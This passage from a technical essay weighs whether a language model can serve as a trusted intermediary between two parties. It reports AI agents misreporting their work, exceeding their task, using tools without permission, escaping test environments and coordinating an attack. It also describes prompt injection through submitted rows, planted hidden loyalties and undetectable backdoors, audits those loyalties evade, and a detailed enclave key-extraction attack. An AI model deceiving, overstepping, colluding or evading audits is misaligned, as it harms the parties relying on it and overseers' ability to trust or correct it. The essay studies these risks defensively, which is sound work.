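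With a plain prompt, the model reads the question and all eight rows as one text. If the model may answer freely, B can use the instruction to request A's whole list. If a filter passes only whole numbers from 0 to 4, at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits can leak, but B still chooses what those bits reveal and can make the model return any false count the filter allows.

With fixed control flow, the firms first agree on a program. For each row of B's list, the program asks the model whether the row names the same business as Northgate Dental, then as Hall & Sons Bakery, and so on. The model sees one row from each list at a time and may answer only "yes" or "no". Code then counts how many of B's rows received at least one "yes". B's instruction appears in only four of the 16 questions. The instruction cannot affect the answers for B's other three rows, which still produce two matches, so the final count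 is 2 or 3.

The instruction's effect depends on which rows the code counts. If it counted A's rows instead, the instruction could get a "yes" for all four of A's customers and raise the result to 4. B could also control the entire count by filling its list with instructions, since each row can add one.

B can still use a single row to learn something about A's customers. Suppose B writes an instruction in that row to answer "yes" only if A's customer is a transport company, and fills its other rows with names that match nothing. The count then reveals whether A has a customer in transport. The firms can prevent this by never showing the model rows from both lists together. Instead, the model reads one row at a time and returns the company's number in a public register. Code checks that the number exists and compares the two sets of numbers. An instruction in B's list can then at most put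 a wrong number in B's own set.

| Design | Count that one malicious row can produce | What that row can reveal about A's list |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, free answer | Any | Possibly everything |
| Plain prompt, whole number from 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | Up to 2.32 bits on a subject B chooses |
| Program that asks about one pair at a time | 2 or 3 | Whether any customer fits a description B chooses |
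| Program that turns each row into a register number | 2 or 3 | Whether A has one particular customer |

The last design also needs much less processing for long lists. Two lists of 10,000 names make 100 million pairs but only 20,000 rows. However, the design depends on a register that includes the customers, and the model can still assign an honestly submitted row to the wrong company.

Research plans are harder to split up this way. A program could ask the model to compare the plans one experiment at a time, so that an instruction planted in one experiment would affect only the comparisons involving that experiment. But whether two projects compete may depend on how their experiments fit together, and the model must read both plans at once to judge that.

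### False data in the right format

Firm B can add Kestrel Logistics to its list and get the same result as in the last row of the table, without any instruction. The added row has the right format, the program follows its steps, the model assigns the correct number, and B learns from the count whether Kestrel is a customer of A. No filter, detector or fixed program can determine that B has never done business with Kestrel, and MPC would also accept the false entry.

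The firms can require evidence with each row, such as an invoice that the customer has digitally signed. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a document. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if B changes one character of the invoice. Code can run this check before the model reads anything, and B would then need Kestrel's help to add Kestrel to its list. A signature proves who approved a document but not that its contents are true, so B could still invent a customer by registering a company and signing in its name.

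Signatures also do not show whether a list is complete. If B wants the count to look low, it can leave out Hall and Sons. An accountant who has seen B's books could sign a statement of how many customers B has, and the code could reject a list of any other length. The firms would then rely on a human third party again, but one who never sees A's data.

Nobody signs research plans, but a group can submit the code, records and notes that a real project leaves behind. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which access to code, logs and execution traces raised the accuracy of research audits from 55% to 82%. A group could forge this material too, but that would take more work. Submitting it also puts more private data into the environment and gives a dishonest group more text in which to place an instruction.

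Penalties can deter lies that are discovered later. The judge in Parauapebas set the fine at 10% of the value of the claim, about 84,000 reais. He found no concrete harm to the case and meant the fine as a deterrent, according to *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026). He could impose it because the petition was in the court's files. An intermediary that erases everything after a run destroys the proof of what each party submitted.

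The parties can keep that proof without keeping the data in the environment. Before the run, each gives the other its file in a sealed digital envelope, and the code checks that each envelope matches the file that party submits. If the joint campaign later shows that Kestrel was never B's customer, A can demand that B open the envelope before a judge, and their contract can treat a refusal as an admission. This works for customer lists because facts about customers tend to come to light. It works less well for research plans, because a group that lists experiments it never meant to carry out can always say that it changed its mind.

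## A model that favours one party

An intermediary model can favour one side even when both parties submit honest files. It may have learned a bias in training, such as preferring whichever file it reads first. Someone may have secretly trained it to serve one party, or it may act on an aim that nobody intended. Ordinary tests find learned biases fairly easily, but they are much less effective against a model that behaves well until it receives a particular input.

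### Preference for one position

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from law. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Language models wrote arguments for both sides, and a judge model read the facts and the arguments and chose a winner. Suttle and Lillis then repeated part of the experiment with the parties in the opposite order. They tested 20 judge models, counting a model twice if it was tested with both more and less reasoning. The table shows six of them.

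| Judge model | Winner changed after the swap | First party won | Usual answer when given no arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 51.3% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.2% | 50.9% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1% | 43.5% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 23.3% | 40.9% | 90% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 72% |

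A test that only counts how often each position wins can pass a model that is guessing. GPT-5 nano chose the first party about half the time, which is balanced on average, but a coin toss would give the same result and would change the winner in half the trials.

Some of the changes are ordinary randomness. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided the cases repeatedly without any arguments, it gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree at most about 6% of the time. The swap changed 18% of its verdicts, far more than that. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree up to 15% of the time. The swap changed 11% of its verdicts, so order may have had no effect.

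Seven of the 20 judges significantly favoured one position, two favouring the first party and five the second. Suttle and Lillis count an eighth, a Gemini model, although its reported figures are almost even.

Models comparing chatbot answers and other short texts often do worse. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports that eight models judging answers that contained advertising were inconsistent after a swap in 31.4% of cases on average, and the most consistent model in 24.4%. Twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) kept their verdicts in 64.8% of comparisons on average. Three small models in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) were inconsistent in 25 to 76% of comparisons.

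The parties can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the direction differs between models. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose whichever text came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second position. Order affected its choice between two summaries in 908 comparisons. It picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in one.

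The order in which the parties speak can also affect whether a verdict is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), debate judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

### The swap test

Suppose Alice and Bob ask whose business plan is riskier, and the model may answer "first" or "second". The environment can catch a model that favours one party by running it twice on the same files, with the labels A and B swapped the second time, and requiring the answer to switch as well.

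| Answer with Alice's plan first | Answer with Bob's plan first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "first" | "second" | Alice's plan is riskier |
| "second" | "first" | Bob's plan is riskier |
| "first" | "first" | No verdict |
| "second" | "second" | No verdict |

If the question is instead whether two research plans compete, their order should make no difference, so the code requires the same answer in both orders.

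Code inside the environment has to make this comparison and release only the result. Releasing both answers would allow four possible outcomes and could leak up to 2 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for the three results in the table. The parties can reduce the maximum to one bit by having the code choose at random whenever the two answers conflict. The environment must also clear the model's context between the runs, or the model could make its second answer fit the first.

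Running the model once, with the parties in random order, takes less computation. Neither party is favoured beforehand, but one may still lose because of its position, and nobody will know. With the swap test, a judge like Claude Sonnet 4.5 would return no verdict in almost a fifth of hard legal cases. That is inconvenient, but a verdict in those cases would have depended on which party came first.

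The test works best when the two files play the same role. In the patent sale, the seller's lowest price and the buyer's highest price are not interchangeable, so the code can swap the order of the files but must keep the labels "buyer" and "seller" on the correct files. The test can't be used in an audit of one firm's code, because there is no second file to swap.

Swapping the plans' positions also does not reveal a bias tied to the text itself. A model that prefers Bob's plan because it is longer, better written or recognisably Bob's will prefer it in both positions.

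### Preference for text written by a model

One such bias concerns writing style. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five language models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to recommend one of the two options. A small group of people made the same choices without knowing who had written what.

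| Author of the model-written text | Item | People chose it | Models chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Film summaries | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Paper abstracts | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Film summaries | 57% | 56% |

The gap for products is too large to dismiss easily, although only 13 people took part, six for each type of item. The results for abstracts are less clear, since people also preferred GPT-4's versions. Yu (2025) objects in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that nobody told the models who had written each text, so they may have responded to something other than AI authorship. This makes little practical difference for two parties, because a model that prefers a certain style gives an advantage to the party that writes in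 it, whether or not the model is told who the author is.

A model's preference for the text in one position can hide its preference for a style. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the model-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. Because each text comes first equally often, the model-written one wins only 58% of the time overall. Parties who want to measure style bias should look at the verdicts that stay the same when the two texts switch places. They should also measure it on their own task, because position bias varies by task. GPT-4 chose the first film summary 73% of the time but the first abstract only 47% of the time.

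If Bob's assistant and the intermediary are the same model, Alice may worry that it will favour its own writing in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for this in Laurito and colleagues' data. All five models had both written texts and chosen between them, which gives a grid of 25 combinations for each type of item. Żatuchin described the share *y* of choices in which model *j* picked model *i*'s text as

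*y*_ij = μ + *a*_i + *b*_j + γ[*i* = *j*].

Here μ is the overall average, *a*_i is how much model *i*'s writing is favoured across all models, and *b*_j is how much model *j* favours model-written text in general. The term γ applies only when a model judges its own text, so it measures any extra preference for that text.

Over all three types of item, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. If the models had preferred their own text by five points, the data would very probably have shown it, but a two-point preference might not have been detected. By comparison, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time. The models shared a preference for model-written text, and any extra preference for their own was small.

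Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he notes that the question bears on his business. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Other work he reviews has mixed results. Among 20 judges comparing texts of equal quality, eight favoured their own writing and nine marked it down. In several experiments, models favoured text by related models from the same developer by about 3 to 12 points.

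The two research groups could have the environment rewrite both plans in one style before the comparison. In an experiment that Żatuchin cites, this reduced self-preference by only a third to a half. The rewriting model can also introduce mistakes.

### A loyalty that somebody planted

The biases described so far help whichever party happens to write in the right style or come first. A model with a hidden loyalty instead has a concealed tendency to serve one particular party. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, contrast this with an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed trigger produces a fixed response. A loyal model could advance its party's interests in many situations and in different ways.

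Lamerton and Roger built limited examples by training three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. The models encouraged users to carry out extreme and harmful acts, but only if the user already held extreme views and the act would help that politician. They did so in about 70% of new conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations where the act would have helped another politician. Their answers to everyday requests barely differed from those of the original models.

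An intermediary with a similar loyalty could handle thousands of patent sales fairly but still favour one particular buyer. Erasing its memory between runs would not remove the loyalty, which is in its weights.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI systems secretly loyal to the leaders of an institution could help a small group seize power. A patent is worth much less than that kind of power, but many people could tamper with a model. The developer's employees control the model's training, a company that adapts an open model can train it further, and a dishonest host can load an altered copy. The developer may even be one of the parties. If Google were the buyer, the seller would have good reason to object to using Gemma, which Google developed.

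Outsiders can also influence training by publishing text that a developer later collects. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A loyalty is harder to plant. In their own comparison, a model learned a fixed trigger phrase completely from fewer than 900 examples, but it took about 60,000 to produce a loyalty that worked 70% of the time. This suggests that a hidden loyalty is more likely to come from someone with control over the training data than from a stranger who publishes a few poisoned documents.

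### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are impossible to find in practice. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir published two such proofs in 2022 for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. An intermediary that reads two files and answers "yes" or "no" is a classifier.

The first result applies to any classifier and uses a digital signature as the trigger. The altered program checks whether one part of its input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the program returns the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it runs the original model. A tester who found an input on which the altered program and the original model differ would have forged a signature. So if nobody can forge signatures, which is a standard assumption in cryptography, no practical amount of testing will reveal the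 backdoor.

This proof covers only testers who submit inputs and read the answers, and somebody who examines the program may find the signature check. The second result covers people who can inspect the model, but only for a few simple types. One is random Fourier features, a method that passes data through randomly chosen waves and trains only the final step. The attacker draws the supposedly random numbers from a subtly altered distribution. Even with the full model and its training data, an observer with realistic computing power can't tell whether the model has a backdoor, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

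Developers train every layer of a modern language model, so the second proof doesn't apply to Gemma or GPT. Inspecting such a model's weights might reveal a backdoor, but isn't guaranteed to.

Constraining the inputs gives some protection here. A secure signature takes several hundred bits, which fit easily into a research plan but not into a 32-bit integer. A millionaire could still use one exact amount as a trigger, but he would then have to submit that amount as his fortune.

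In 2024 Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function *f*, meaning that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*). A user who wants *f*(*x*) picks a random *r*, asks the model for *f*(*x* + *r*) and *f*(*r*), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question on its own looks random, so a trigger hidden in *x* never reaches the model. If the model is right on nearly all random inputs, the result is very probably correct.

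The method depends on a known pattern in the correct answers, and the results cover linear functions, polynomials and certain others. Whether two research plans compete follows no such pattern. The groups could have another program paraphrase both plans, which would probably destroy a signature hidden in the choice of words. A trigger that consists of a topic or a laboratory's usual methods would survive paraphrasing, and the groups would still have no proof of whether the model favours one of them.

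### Models that go beyond their task

A model may also act in ways that nobody planned. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company's own testing found more deceptive behavior than in earlier models. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it used outside tools and services without permission.

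In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and getting it to keep working when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up, but it did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within scope or reporting its work.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, has a related problem. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, a pre-release version completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2%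 of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

All of these models were agents, meaning they could use tools such as a web browser or a command line. An intermediary that can only answer "yes" or "no" cannot contact a website or change a file, provided its isolation holds. The parties should check this isolation carefully, since Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments meant to contain them. A regulator's audit carries more risk than a comparison of two texts if the model has access to the firm's live database. Giving the model a copy of the database on a machine with no network connection would be safer.

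The evidence of misreporting is more relevant to an intermediary than the evidence of unauthorised actions, because the research groups have less ability to catch a false report. A user can compare an agent's account of its work with the files it changed, but the groups have no similar way to check the intermediary's verdict.

Still, these incidents give little reason to expect that a model would side with the buyer against the seller. According to press accounts, GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its limits to finish its tasks. An intermediary with the same tendency would more likely give a confident verdict that the files don't support, because a verdict looks like a finished task. Allowing a third answer, "cannot tell", would let the model admit that it can't decide, but would leak slightly more information.

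### Collusion

Collusion here means the intermediary works with one party, or another model, against a party that relies on it. Either party can use prompt injection, whereas a colluding model treats one party differently because of who they are.

The model can collude with Bob only if it recognises him or a signal in his file and can help him through its answer. Format rules limit the signals his file can carry, and the output filter limits what the answer can contain. The model can still change a "no" to a "yes", or use the permitted bit to answer a question Bob chose.

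Bob may also use an assistant that runs the same model as the intermediary. The assistant prepares his file and could hide a message in it for the intermediary. Language models can write such messages in text that looks innocent to other readers, so Alice might not notice one even if she saw the file. She can insist on an intermediary from a developer whose models neither side uses.

The third possibility is that the intermediary cooperates with later copies of itself. A stateless model cannot leave a message for its next run unless somebody feeds an earlier answer back into the system. But copies with the same weights tend to make the same choices in the same situation, so they can follow a common policy without communicating. If training had taught the model to favour one company, every copy would do so from its first run.

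There is little direct evidence on whether a model would favour one party. Shumailov and colleagues did not test for collusion, and the figures on self-preference measure a preference for certain writing, not cooperation. The best evidence that models from one developer will work together against instructions comes from agents with tools. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Those agents found a channel between them. An intermediary has far less opportunity to coordinate if its only output is one bit, released after its run has ended.

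### What a clean test record proves

If a model gives a wrong verdict with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of no wrong verdicts in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When this chance is below 5%, a record with no wrong verdicts is strong evidence against that value of *p*. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so after 1,000 trials with no wrong verdicts, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

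This limit applies only to cases like those in the trials, and Bob can submit a different kind. Suppose a particular eight-digit number makes the model favour him, and each trial file contains one random eight-digit number.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance that the trials included the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1 in 100,000 |
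| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 in 10,000 |

The statement about the failure rate remains correct. A model that fails on one random file in 100 million has a failure rate well below 0.03%, but it still fails every time Bob includes his number.

The parties can look for simpler loyalties by swapping identities instead of positions. They attach Bob's name to one of two invented plans, run the model, then move his name to the other plan and run it again. If the verdict depends on which plan has his name, the model favours or dislikes him. The parties should repeat the test with other names as a control, because verdicts also vary at random. Lamerton and Roger used a similar control when they tested their 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. Using prompts based on full knowledge of the loyalty, they detected loyalty in 18% of responses about the politician the model favoured and 4 to 8%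 of responses about the others.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models may well be better at this.

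An intermediary is easier to test realistically than an agent, because it sees only text and remembers no earlier run. The two groups could mix their real plans with 99 invented pairs whose correct verdicts they have agreed on. If the model can't tell which pair is real and distorts one verdict at random, there is only a 1% chance that it distorts the real one and so passes every test. But this doesn't help if Bob's real plan contains a trigger that the invented plans lack.

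### Audits for hidden aims

Besides counting wrong answers, auditors can search for the model's aim directly. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model exploited known errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and it had learned to conceal this. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective within three days. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

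In 2026, Lamerton and Roger applied similar methods to their politically loyal models, but only those that need no access to the weights. They varied how much the auditor knew in advance. For each level of knowledge, they tried five fixed techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its reply, and collected 30 responses per technique from each model.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate of any technique on any model |
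|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| Whom the model serves | 17% |

The 17% came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. When Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples with a much larger amount of ordinary training data, the loyalty still worked 56 to 65% of the time, but the highest detection rate fell to about 3%.

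They also used Petri, an AI agent that holds test conversations with a model and rates its behavior. Petri could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals until it was given both the politician's identity and the activating situation. Even then, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking responses in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the version trained to be loyal.

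Two parties have one advantage over these auditors, because each has the other as an obvious suspect. The last row of the table covers this case, and most attempts there still failed. The samples are also small. With no detections in 30 responses, a given technique could still plausibly detect a given model's loyalty up to 9.5% of the time. Lamerton and Roger's models were loyal in one unusual situation, and a loyalty that affected every patent sale involving one buyer would be easier to find by swapping the parties' names.

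Searching the training data worked much better. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each set of training data and rated how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven highest-rated conversations came from the harmful part. When about 3% was harmful, one of the three highest-rated conversations did, which would still be enough to start an investigation. An attacker could write subtler examples to avoid detection, and Lamerton and Roger cite research suggesting that seemingly harmless data can pass on hidden traits.

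They did not test methods that examine the model's internal calculations, which they think may work better. Earlier researchers had detected some planted backdoors this way, but it is unclear whether the methods would work on a model whose trainer had tried to evade them. Two parties who choose Gemma can at least try these methods, since its weights are public, but they can't search its training data because Google doesn't publish it.

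## Proving which model ran and that it kept nothing

The tests and audits apply only to the weights that were examined, so their results no longer count if the host loads different weights on the day of the run. The two research groups need evidence that the environment is running the model they examined and that no copy of their plans survives the run. An enclave can supply much of this evidence, provided the groups trust the companies that made its processors and anyone with access to the machine.

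### How an enclave identifies its contents

On current servers, an enclave is usually a confidential virtual machine (Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP), a complete operating system and its programs, which the processor isolates from the rest of the computer. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator never receives. Large models also need a graphics processor, and Nvidia extended the protected area to its own chips with the H100. Nvidia has published only an outline of the design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the rest together by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip.

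1. The processor computes a hash of the software as the virtual machine starts. A hash is a number of a few hundred bits calculated from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same one.
2. The graphics processor starts in stages, and each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next stage's software before running it. A firewall then closes the chip's memory and most of its controls to the host.
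3. The graphics processor and its driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it. These keys protect the data that passes between the two chips.
4. The graphics processor signs a report containing hashes of its firmware and settings. The signing key comes from a secret that Nvidia burned into the chip at the factory. Software in the virtual machine checks the signature, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates behind it, and compares the hashes with Nvidia's reference values.
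5. The same software hashes the model's weights and stops if the result differs from the agreed hash.
6. Alice sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains her number, the hash of the software and a new encryption key. She checks the signature, the number and the hash, then encrypts her plan with the key. Bob does the same with a random number of his own.

The random number shows that the report is new. Without it, the host could show Alice a genuine report from last week, when the machine still held the right model.

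Nvidia's report covers the firmware and the driver but not the model. Only step 5 identifies the weights, so Alice has to know that the software includes this step. She can build the software from its published source code, hash the result and compare it with the hash in the report. She can also hash her own copy of Gemma. If she had to rely on the host for the expected hashes, she would learn nothing from the comparison.

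### What the signature proves

If the checks succeed, and nobody has stolen a signing key, a genuine chip reported that it had loaded this software. Mathematics ensures that nobody can forge the signature without the key, but it doesn't show that the chip hashed the software correctly, kept other programs out, or ran what it had loaded. For all of that, the parties rely on Intel or AMD and on Nvidia. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on running models in enclaves, accordingly lists a sound signing key and correct measurements among the things the service provider must guarantee.

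The attestation report also covers only what the machine loaded, not what it calculated afterward, so linking a particular "yes" to a particular run requires another signature on each answer. Nor does a model's hash reveal whether the model has a hidden loyalty. Attestation lets the groups apply their test results to the real run, but it doesn't make those results stronger.

Anything the processor doesn't hash can compromise the rest of the system. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain small programs that the operating system executes. An attack called BadAML uses such programs to read and change private memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on enclaves, Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values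 for these tables. Without them, a customer can't tell a harmless table from a malicious one.

Outsiders have also had trouble inspecting the graphics processor. Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million register addresses that an H100 exposes to its host. The share that returned a value fell from 7.94% with protection off to about 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses, with it on. Nvidia has not documented what most of these remaining registers do. The team also examined six routes that carry data between the host and the H100. On five of them, the main contents were encrypted, but the host could still see or alter some signals or learn something from timing. For example, large transfers took measurably longer than small ones, which might reveal the length of a research plan unless both groups pad their files to a fixed size. The team could not assess the protection on the sixth route, which carries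 the users' data and the model's weights, because Nvidia's software is closed.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a speed loss of about 1 to 3% on the newer B200 when the software was well configured, and 30 to 40% when it was not. They work for Confidential.ai, and they assumed the hardware was secure and left out the time needed for attestation and for starting the virtual machine.

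### Physical attacks on the processors

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. In the table, SGX is an older Intel enclave that protects a single program, and DDR4 and DDR5 are two generations of memory.

| Attack | Published | Equipment | Protection broken | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
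| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | A key for signing reports, in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | The same kind of key on Intel; secret keys of protected programs on AMD |

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

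The attack relies on Intel's server chips encrypting memory deterministically, which means the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer who can't read a value can still recognise it when it reappears.

To sign a report, Intel's software picks a secret one-time number *k* and computes two numbers, *r* and *s*, that form the signature. With *z* as the hash of the report and *d* as the secret key, they satisfy

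*s* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) / *k*,

where all calculations are remainders after division by a fixed prime number. The software speeds up the work with a table of values computed from public numbers, and looks up one entry for every few bits of *k*. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry as the software fills the table, and later sees which entry it reads. If the table has 16 entries, each lookup reveals four bits of *k*. Once the attacker has all of *k*, the equation gives the key: *d* = (*s* × *k* − *z*) / *r*.

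Chuang and colleagues could sign any attestation report they liked with a key taken from a fully updated machine. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran programs on a graphics processor with no protection, and both attestations still passed.

For the two research groups, this is worse than a leak from one machine. A dishonest host could take a key from a server it owns and process the plans on an ordinary computer. It could then send Alice a report with the correct hash and her random number, and all her checks would succeed.

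The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system. A host already has both, but an outsider would have to get past guards and biometric locks in a large data centre. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes, while the review by Ritual's employee gives about fifteen. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, considers maintenance staff and government surveillance more likely routes, and notes that the attack leaves no trace.

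### What the makers replied and what 2026 added

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, but treats such physical attacks as beyond what its processors are meant to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update. SecurityWeek lists remedies from the WireTap researchers, such as non-deterministic encryption, but most would require new hardware.

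Some enclave users have instead begun to check where a machine is, by requiring proof that it is in a known data centre or by accepting only processors on a list. Ordinary attestation doesn't prove location. Ritual's employee points out that anyone can download the firmware that Google Cloud uses and run it on a genuine Intel chip in a basement, and the resulting report will look like one from Google. Microsoft's Azure does sign a statement that the machine is in its cloud, but the underlying hardware report describes Microsoft's software instead of the customer's. Intel has published a standard called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets operators sign for the processors they control, but it had not released the tools for it when the review appeared.

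Rowhammer attacks don't require physical access to the machine. They read the same parts of a memory chip so often that nearby bits flip. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes one that uses an Nvidia RTX 3060 to gain full control of the host computer. The researchers said that two such attacks would also work on the RTX 6000. These cards use a different type of memory from the H100, and the attack didn't target confidential computing, so it is more a reason to watch for further results than evidence that Nvidia's enclaves have failed.

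Attestation is still useful with a reputable host, because a dishonest employee would have to bring equipment to the machine and could not simply log in. Alice shouldn't rely on attestation if Bob or a friend of his owns the machine. A guarded data centre gives little protection against a government that orders the operator to cooperate. In 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and can forbid the recipient to mention the demand. The letters might extend to chip makers, if those companies keep the root keys of their processors, but Ritual's employee acknowledges that this is speculation.

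### Nvidia's memory

Shumailov and colleagues criticized the H100 and H200 over the confidentiality of memory as well as statelessness. Sources disagree about whether Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, fixed the confidentiality problem. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the B100 encrypts its memory, but they could not test this because no cloud provider yet offered the chip with the protection switched on. *CloakLM* (2026) states that both generations leave memory unencrypted, because encryption would slow down every access, and only control which programs may read it. Asad and Grunseid describe Blackwell's memory as encrypted in their introduction, but the encrypted links they measure all run between chips.

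None of these papers reports inspecting the memory itself, so the parties should assume that their data is stored there unencrypted. The risk is smaller than it sounds because an H100's memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia doesn't claim to protect against someone who opens the package, and that anyone who tried would probably destroy the chip. Blackwell encrypts the links between graphics processors, which matters for models too large for one. On the H100, that traffic had to take a slower route through the host.

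The H100 can erase its memory in two ways. When a program releases memory, the driver sends the chip a signed order to overwrite it. A reset deletes all keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it again. Gu and colleagues found that the host can read the erasure orders and tamper with the signal that reports their completion, so the two groups could ask for a full reset after their run instead of relying on the driver's erasures. A reset would be simpler than switching the machine off, but they would have to trust Nvidia's claim that it works.

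### When the weights are secret

Developers of the strongest models keep the weights secret, but they can still run the models in an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a developer could send encrypted weights that only an attested enclave can decrypt. The host then sees neither the weights nor the data. The parties can't examine the weights either and see only a hash of them. If the developer attests the model both times, the hash can show that today's model is the one they tested last month through the developer's website, but it can't show what is in the model.

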